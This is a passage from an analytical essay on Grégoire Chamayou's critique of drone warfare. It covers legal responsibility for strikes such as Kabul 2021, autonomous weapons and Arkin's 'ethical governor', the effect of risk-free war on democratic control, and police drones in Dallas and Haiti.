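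Schuppli, in *Deadly Algorithms*, doubts that formal responsibility is enough. In criminal law, prosecutors look for one person who directly caused the harm, and in a drone strike there may be nobody below the president's office who fits that description. Prosecuting the lowest ranks, as the United States did after its soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, can protect the people above them. Schuppli suggests borrowing from civil lawsuits over poisons such as Agent Orange, in which many parties contributed to the harm. But most of those suits failed, and they sought compensation rather than punishment.

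Chamayou's own vocabulary weakens his case that nobody is responsible. In his 2014 review for La Vie des idées, Jeangène Vilmer points out that Chamayou calls all drone operators "killers", which implies that somebody is responsible.

Defenders can also point out that drones record what their crews see, which gives investigators more evidence than they would have after a firefight. Recording has not obviously made the strikes safer. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* cites a study of Afghanistan in 2010–11 which found that drones were ten times more likely than piloted aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Outsiders also can make little use of the recordings while the government keeps them secret.

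The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 supports both sides. Three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone crew fired a missile at a car in a family's courtyard. It killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine others, seven of them children. The military at first insisted that it had stopped a bomber. It admitted its mistake after journalists reconstructed Ahmadi's day, partly from security footage from his office that showed him loading containers of water.

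The Intercept (2021) reports that the Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and communication breakdowns during eight hours of surveillance. He found no violation of the laws of war and recommended no criminal discipline. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, publicly said he was fully responsible, but in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that nobody would be punished. The errors were much like those at Uruzgan, where six officers were disciplined. Commanders evidently have a good deal of choice about discipline, whatever weapon their forces use.

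German courts had to decide whether responsibility extends to a country that hosts part of the kill chain. Signals between crews in the United States and drones over Yemen pass through a relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. Two Yemenis who had lost relatives in a 2012 strike sued to make the German government ensure that the United States used the base lawfully. They won in part on appeal in 2019 but lost at the next level in 2020. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed their complaint on 15 July 2025.

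The court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad if the danger is sufficiently connected to German state authority and there is a serious risk of systematic violations of international law. The judges did not find such a risk in the American strikes, so the families lost. Still, the ruling means that a state can in principle be answerable for a single step in the process that leads to a death.

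Chamayou's claim about responsibility needs correcting here. In Uruzgan, and largely in Kabul, investigators could work out who had done what. They recommended no prosecutions because they concluded that no one had broken the law, and the Yemenis lost their case because the judges saw no serious risk of systematic violations. An honest mistake is generally not a war crime, and a long chain of people and machines protects the people in it mainly because it produces so many honest mistakes.

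### "The Fabrication of Political Automata"

Chamayou's argument is much stronger when applied to autonomous weapons, because nobody takes the final decision to fire. His chapter "The Fabrication of Political Automata" is largely a reply to Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who wanted to program military robots to obey the laws of war. In Arkin's design, one program proposes an attack and another, an "ethical governor", checks it against a coded version of those laws and blocks it if it would break them. Arkin thought a robot might behave more humanely than soldiers do, because it feels no fear or anger and wants no revenge. He said he hoped such machines would never be needed, but he expected wars to continue.

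Chamayou objects in principle to letting a machine decide to kill, for two reasons. It denies human dignity by equating a person's death with the destruction of an object. It also makes the machine both weapon and combatant, which breaks the distinction the law of armed conflict rests on, between weapons, which are things, and combatants, who are people and can stand trial.

If such a robot massacres civilians, what would otherwise be a war crime looks like an industrial accident. The general can say that he never ordered it to attack those people. The state that owns it can blame a manufacturing fault, the manufacturer can blame the programmers, and putting the robot on trial would be absurd. Chamayou adds that the only person who directly set off the killing may be the victim, by moving in the wrong way, as with a landmine.

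Arkin's side can reply that preventing crimes is better than punishing them, just as a device that stops a car from speeding does more good than a fine. Chamayou answers that the car still has a driver to hold responsible if something goes wrong. The ethical program is also only software, and the owner can remove or rewrite it while keeping the weapon. Chamayou therefore regards the promise of ethical robots as a way of getting the public to accept killer robots.

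Existing law covers more of this than Chamayou acknowledges. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians can be prosecuted for an indiscriminate attack, however the weapon selected its target. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon passed its tests and then failed in a way nobody had foreseen. Commanders are also liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented, but a machine is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

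Chamayou argues that none of this happens by accident. He draws on the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who wrote about Germany's V-1 flying bombs in 1944, for the idea that people have to work hard to make it look as if nobody is acting. A program that weighs civilian deaths against military advantage needs a threshold, and whoever sets it decides many future attacks at once. Chamayou's example involves planning software rather than a robot. At the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software predicted that 22 proposed air strikes would each kill more than thirty civilians, and General Tommy Franks told his staff to go ahead with all of them.

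The example also shows that responsibility need not disappear, since an investigator who had the software's settings and knew who had approved them would know whom to question. Chamayou seems to think that automation concentrates power at the top while spreading legal blame among everyone below. He sees the same concentration of power in remotely piloted drones, and cites a four-star general who watched a Predator's video from his office for hours, then ordered the strike by phone and specified which bomb to use.

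Robots also cannot refuse an order. Chamayou tells a story from the Paris revolution of July 1830, in which a duke orders the National Guard to fire on the insurgents. The Guard refuses, so he orders the army to fire on the Guard. The army refuses too, so he orders it to fire on itself, but nobody is left to carry out the order. Arkin's list of human weaknesses leaves out this capacity for disobedience, which Chamayou considers the most important limit on violence outside the law. In the Uruzgan transcript, however, nobody refused to take part, although people were involved at every stage of the attack and some of them had doubts. The camera operator did say, after seeing women and children among the survivors, that he would not be comfortable shooting at them.

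### The argument in 2026

The engineer Moudden (2026), in *Tuer sans décider*, describes the same gap in responsibility as Chamayou does. The designer could not foresee the circumstances, the commander could not know which targets the machine would choose, and each can pass the blame to the next. Moudden adds a problem of evidence. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported on a Turkish-made drone used in Libya the year before, which may have attacked retreating fighters without an operator's approval. Nobody has been able to establish whether it did, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether a person or a program is choosing its targets. Investigators who cannot tell whether a human being made the decision are worse off than McHale was.

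Moudden disagrees with Chamayou about why states adopt autonomous weapons. He argues that each state fears losing to an enemy with faster machines, and the result is a race that nobody chose. This fits Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between operator and drone and gives both armies a reason to let software finish the attack, but not the campaign in Pakistan, where the people under the drones had nothing comparable. If Chamayou is right, citizens could stop the development of these weapons by opposing their own government's programme, and he wants them to do so before the weapons exist. If Moudden is right, a state that gives them up alone puts itself at a disadvantage, so its rivals have to be bound as well. His model is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Both reject the idea that better software could restore a person who answers for the death.

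Drone swarms make it harder to establish who answers for a death. Cuer (2026), in *Du drone à l'essaim*, asks how the law of armed conflict should treat a swarm, which is both a weapon and a way of fighting. He begins with Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025. Drones took off from a container near an air base while their operators coordinated the attack from a bunker some 1,900 kilometres away. Ukraine said each drone had its own pilot, so in principle an investigator could trace each explosion to a person. But if the drones in a swarm divide the targets among themselves, even a complete record might not show any one machine choosing a particular victim. Investigators would have to start with whoever launched the swarm and the limits they set on where it could go, for how long and what it could attack.

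## Does war without risk to soldiers weaken citizens' control, and what happens when drones are used at home?

A state that fights with drones does not have to ask its own people to risk their lives. Chamayou thinks this solves, in the government's favour, a problem that political philosophers have struggled with since the seventeenth century.

### Why die for the state?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people set up a state to stay alive, and owe it obedience because it protects them. But in wartime the state sends those same people to the front. Hobbes replied that everyone has a duty to defend in war the authority that protects them in peace. Chamayou points out that this reverses the bargain, because subjects must now protect the state and still obey it, even though it has stopped protecting them.

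Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered, a century later, that anyone who wants a state's protection must accept the risks of preserving it. A citizen's life is partly "a conditional gift of the state", and the state may ask for it back. G. W. F. Hegel thought this made no sense if the state existed only to protect people and their property, since nobody makes a life secure by sacrificing it. He thought a state could ask for this sacrifice only if it stood for something higher than safety.

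Immanuel Kant argued that a ruler who wants to send citizens to war needs their free consent, given through their representatives. He rejected the idea that a king may use his people in war because they multiplied under his care, as a farmer may slaughter chickens he raised. Chamayou takes from Kant's argument the idea of a citizenship based on exposure to death, in which people have a right to control a government that can get them killed.

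Kant also predicted that a king who stays out of danger may start a war as lightly as he would go hunting, whereas citizens who will suffer from the war will hesitate to vote for it. American political scientists took up this idea in the 1990s to explain why democracies might be more peaceful than other states.

Chamayou argues that drones undermine both the right and the prediction. Once war is fought by remote control, citizens would "no longer even have a say in it", in the translation that Wills quotes. This goes too far as a claim about rights. Kant's citizens would also have to pay for the war and live with its debts, and a government that kills in their name owes them an explanation even if none of them is in danger. Chamayou himself says that fear of losses is not the only reason to oppose a war. His more serious claim is that, in practice, citizens and their representatives will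 stop restraining the government if they suffer no casualties of their own.

### Other people's soldiers

Chamayou finds a precedent in the British Empire, which fought many of its wars with colonial troops. He quotes a British song of 1878 whose singers don't want to go to war and plan to stay at home while Indians fight. The future prime minister Lord Salisbury had already warned that treating India as a barracks, from which Britain could draw soldiers without paying for them, tempted it into small wars. In 1902 the economist John Hobson, a critic of imperialism, argued that using colonial troops eased the military burden on the British public but made wars more frequent and more barbarous.

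Chamayou calls this pattern democratic militarism, a term he takes from the political scientist Jonathan Caverley. Voters who bear none of the danger are in the position of Kant's careless king. Economists would call this moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when somebody else will bear the consequences. Drones make strikes less politically damaging because no soldiers come home dead, and less expensive because drones cost less than fighter jets. They also do less harm to a government's reputation, because the strikes look precise.

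This gives Chamayou a good reply to the argument that drones kill fewer civilians than other weapons. The comparison assumes that the government would otherwise have attacked with something worse. If it would have done nothing, the civilian deaths from drones should be compared with zero. A weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike can still kill more in total if it makes strikes easy enough to order.

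Chamayou also makes an argument about class, which he borrows from the sociologist Beverly Silver. Governments that needed millions of conscripts had to keep workers on their side, and they built the welfare state partly in return for workers' service in the world wars. American leaders learned in Vietnam how dangerous this dependence could be, and they turned to volunteers, private contractors and long-distance weapons. On this account, when governments no longer need ordinary citizens to fight, those citizens lose bargaining power over much more than war.

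But the United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, almost thirty years before it armed the Predator. If Silver is right, most Americans had lost this kind of influence by then, and drones only extended the loss to the families of volunteers.

### Do drones make the public readier for war?

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested part of the claim with survey experiments. Participants read a mock news story about a planned United States attack on al-Qaeda camps in Yemen that threatened American targets. The researchers randomly varied whether the attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or paratroopers. Participants then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. The researchers ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and again on 1,202 people recruited online.

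Drones raised support for the attack compared with ground troops, but the differences were "modest". Large numbers backed the attack whatever the method, and support was about the same for drones as for piloted aircraft. People who read about drones expected far fewer American casualties, but they did not think the attack more likely to succeed or less likely to kill civilians. This suggests that support rose slightly because American forces would be safer.

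Walsh and Schulzke find little evidence that drones seriously change the public's willingness to fight terrorism. But their scenario may understate the effect. In it, Al-Qaeda was about to attack Americans, so most people already had a strong reason to support fighting, and drones were less likely to change their minds than in a war with a weaker justification.

However, a later paper by McDonald and Walsh, *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), found no difference in support between using drones and using ground troops. In three experiments, they told participants that the weather had decided between the two, so that participants would not read anything into the government's choice. People who learn that a government chose drones may guess, for example, that ground troops would be in unusual danger there. Walsh also worked on the earlier project, so he was correcting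 his own finding.

The evidence that drones make voters keen on war is therefore weak. But people answering a survey have to think about a war and give an opinion on it, and Chamayou worries that nobody will ask them. Testing that worry requires looking at what governments do when the law says they must get permission.

### When is a war not "hostilities"?

Chamayou ends his book with an article from 1973 in *Science for the People*, a magazine run by American scientists who opposed the Vietnam War. It predicted that Congress would lose control of remote warfare. The machines would be cheap, so Congress would have no budget to object to, and there would be no grieving mothers or wives to protest. The magazine's editors printed the article but rejected its fatalism. They thought the army was turning to machines because it had lost the public's support, which was a sign of weakness.

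In the same year, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution. If a president sends forces into "hostilities" without Congress's approval, he must withdraw them after sixty days, or ninety if they need the extra time to leave safely. The law does not define "hostilities".

Barack Obama reached the sixty-day limit in May 2011, during the NATO air campaign in Libya. Harold Koh, who had defended the drone strikes the year before, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to hostilities. He argued that the mission and the means were limited, that American forces faced little danger and that the fighting was unlikely to escalate. American drones were firing missiles in Libya, but piloted aircraft were attacking too, and Koh's argument would have covered any weapon that kept Americans safe.

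Congress did not accept the argument, but it did not stop the war. On 24 June 2011 the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation. The same day it voted 238 to 180 against a bill to cut off money for most of the American combat role. The campaign went on until October.

The Trump administration relied much more directly on the safety of its forces in 2025, when its strikes on alleged drug boats reached the sixty-day limit. Officials said that drones launched from naval ships carried out most of the attacks, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans. They argued that the strikes were therefore not hostilities and that the president could continue them without Congress's approval. Yet the administration had already told Congress that it was in an armed conflict with the cartels, a claim it used to justify the killings.

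This is very close to what Chamayou feared. The absence of danger to American forces made the decision politically easier, and the government also used it as a legal reason not to seek approval.

In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a measure to stop the boat strikes, and in December the House rejected a similar one by 216 to 210. The strikes continued after both votes. The Senate came closest to restraining Trump over Venezuela after the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a raid in which several American soldiers were wounded. Senators voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution against further military action there, then dropped it a week later on the vice-president's casting vote. Danger to Americans may have made senators more willing to object, but so may the seizure of a foreign head of state.

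Presidents escaped Congress's control long before they had armed drones. Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a vote, and more than 36,000 Americans died. In 1999 Bill Clinton bombed Serbia for 78 days with piloted aircraft, although the House had split 213 to 213 on whether to approve the campaign. For the drone strikes of the 2000s, successive presidents relied on Congress's September 2001 authorisation of force against those responsible for that month's attacks, which they stretched to cover new groups and countries. Secrecy also helped them, since Congress could hardly debate in public a CIA campaign that the government would not acknowledge.

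Legislators can also refuse a war that puts few of their own side at risk. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against joining missile strikes on Syria that would have involved no ground troops. Obama then asked Congress for approval, found little support and called off the attack. Two years later a British drone killed Reyaad Khan in Syria, where Parliament had still not approved military action.

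Drones are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to escape citizens' control. They give an executive that wants to act alone a better excuse, and the excuse works when legislators are unwilling to enforce their own rules.

### The danger that comes home

Chamayou argues that when soldiers are taken off the battlefield, enemies who cannot reach them will tend to take reprisals against civilians in the soldiers' own country. He cites two Chinese strategists who wrote in 1999 that Americans treated their soldiers like "precious china bowls", which showed every opponent where to hit them. Soldiers are supposed to face danger so that civilians don't have to, and too much protection for soldiers could reverse this.

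His evidence for the shift is weak. He quotes an American soldier who says that heavy armour moves the "burden of risk" onto "the civilian populace", but the remark seems to concern people living where the troops are fighting, not families in the United States. A better example is Faisal Shahzad, who tried to blow up a car in Times Square in May 2010 and named American drone strikes among his reasons. But he also named the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan, where American soldiers could be attacked, and al-Qaeda was attacking American civilians before any drone had fired a missile.

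Chamayou was more perceptive about cheap drones. He describes hobbyists building camera drones for a few hundred dollars, and quotes the Russian researcher Eugene Miasnikov, who warned that such a drone could become "a suicide bomber on steroids" and reach a crowded stadium. Within a few years, Islamic State was dropping grenades from hobby drones on Iraqi troops in Mosul. Those attacks were on soldiers in a war zone, so they show how easily the weapon spreads, but not that it will be used mainly against civilians in the countries that first used it.

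### What the book says about police drones

Chamayou spends only about two pages on drones at home, and later includes a picture of a radio-controlled police robot from a 1924 magazine. He says that new weapons are usually tried first on foreigners and at borders. His examples come from 2012 press reports. One company had tested Kestrel, a surveillance balloon that records everything below it, on the US-Mexico border and expected to find a large domestic market. A sheriff's office near Houston had bought a small drone and was open to fitting it with tear gas, rubber bullets or Tasers. Congress had told the aviation authorities to open American airspace to drones by 2015.

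He concludes from this that armed surveillance drones will reach the police unless the public prevents it. He warns people who accept a weapon because it is aimed at foreigners that the police may get it next. He does not say that police would carry out targeted killings, or that the drone campaign in Pakistan was a rehearsal for one at home.

The prediction about surveillance has largely come true. In June 2025, US Customs and Border Protection flew unarmed Predator drones over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and its parent department posted some of the footage online. The border agency's use of drones over the city fits Chamayou's expectation that the technology would move inland from the frontier.

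### Dallas

The best-known killing by a remotely controlled police machine in the United States used a ground robot. In July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist who had served in Afghanistan, shot dead five police officers and injured nine other people at a Black Lives Matter protest in Dallas. Police cornered him in a community college building and spent about two hours trying to persuade him to surrender. The police chief, David Brown, then sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying a pound of the explosive C4, which officers detonated, killing Johnson.

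The ground robot fits Chamayou's wider definition of a drone, which includes any vehicle without a crew, whether on land, at sea or in the air. Brown's explanation that other options "would have exposed our officers to grave danger" also resembles the case for military drones.

Bradley sets out the legal defence in *Deadly Force* (2019). The Supreme Court ruled in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that officers may use deadly force if they have good reason to believe that a suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. Seth Stoughton, a law professor and former police officer, argued that once the law allows deadly force, the choice of weapon makes no difference. By that reasoning, the police could lawfully kill Johnson with explosives because a police marksman could lawfully have shot him. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers.

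The defence is right about the weapon, but it doesn't settle whether police needed to kill Johnson. They had him trapped, and the robot could have delivered a telephone or tear gas instead of explosives. However, he had just killed five people, was refusing to give up and had told negotiators that he had planted bombs, although police found none. He was much closer to being an immediate threat to the officers than a man driving through Pakistan is to a drone crew in Nevada. The robot let police kill him without risking officers in an assault, which may also have led them to stop waiting sooner.

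Dallas did not start a trend among American police. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, and reversed the decision a week later after public protests. The reversal supports Chamayou's view that citizens can still stop such weapons, even when no soldier's life is at stake.

### Haiti

Haiti has gone much further. In March 2025 a task force answering to the prime minister began attacking gangs in the capital, Port-au-Prince, with small drones carrying explosives. It had help from Vectus Global, a company owned by the American military contractor Erik Prince. The gangs controlled most of the city, and the police could not enter many districts without heavy losses. On 20 September 2025 drones aimed at a gang leader's birthday gathering killed at least eight children. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, said in October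 that most of the drone strikes were probably unlawful.

Haiti's government is using explosive drones against its own population in place of police it does not have. Chamayou expected this to happen when a state became strong enough to do without its citizens, but Haiti's government turned to drones because it was too weak to control its territory. Haiti also had no sitting parliament when the strikes began, so the government did not need an argument about "hostilities" to avoid a vote.

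### Was there ever peace at home?

Bradley thinks Chamayou's account of the state is mistaken from the start. Chamayou looks for the conflict between protection and obedience only in war, as if civil life were otherwise peaceful. But the passage he takes from Rousseau comes from a chapter that also defends the death penalty, in which Rousseau says that a state executes a criminal less as a citizen than as an enemy. Hobbes went further, holding that a ruler could put even an innocent subject to death without wronging him, because every subject had authorised the ruler's acts in advance. He also approved of the ancient Athenian practice of banishing powerful men for the harm they might do rather than for any crime. Bradley sees this as an early version of the reasoning behind preventive drone strikes.

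Bradley draws on the political theorist Mark Neocleous, who argues that war and policing have always worked together as parts of state power. On this view, the state had always claimed the right to kill its citizens, so it is misleading to say that military violence spread to the police in Dallas.

This is a fair correction as a reading of Rousseau and Hobbes. It also weakens the suggestion that drones could free a state from asking its citizens to risk their lives, since citizens remain exposed to their own police. But it explains less about Dallas than it seems to. If every state has always claimed this power, that doesn't explain why some police forces use robots to kill and others don't, or why San Francisco reversed its decision.

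The charge also does not hold for the whole book. Just before discussing police drones, Chamayou recalls Samuel Younge, a civil-rights activist shot dead in Alabama in January 1966 after trying to use a whites-only toilet. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a leading civil-rights group, compared his murder to the killing of Vietnamese villagers and held the American government largely responsible for both. Many white opponents of the war insisted that America was not a nation of murderers, but Chamayou writes that black activists recognised the violence because they were already its targets.
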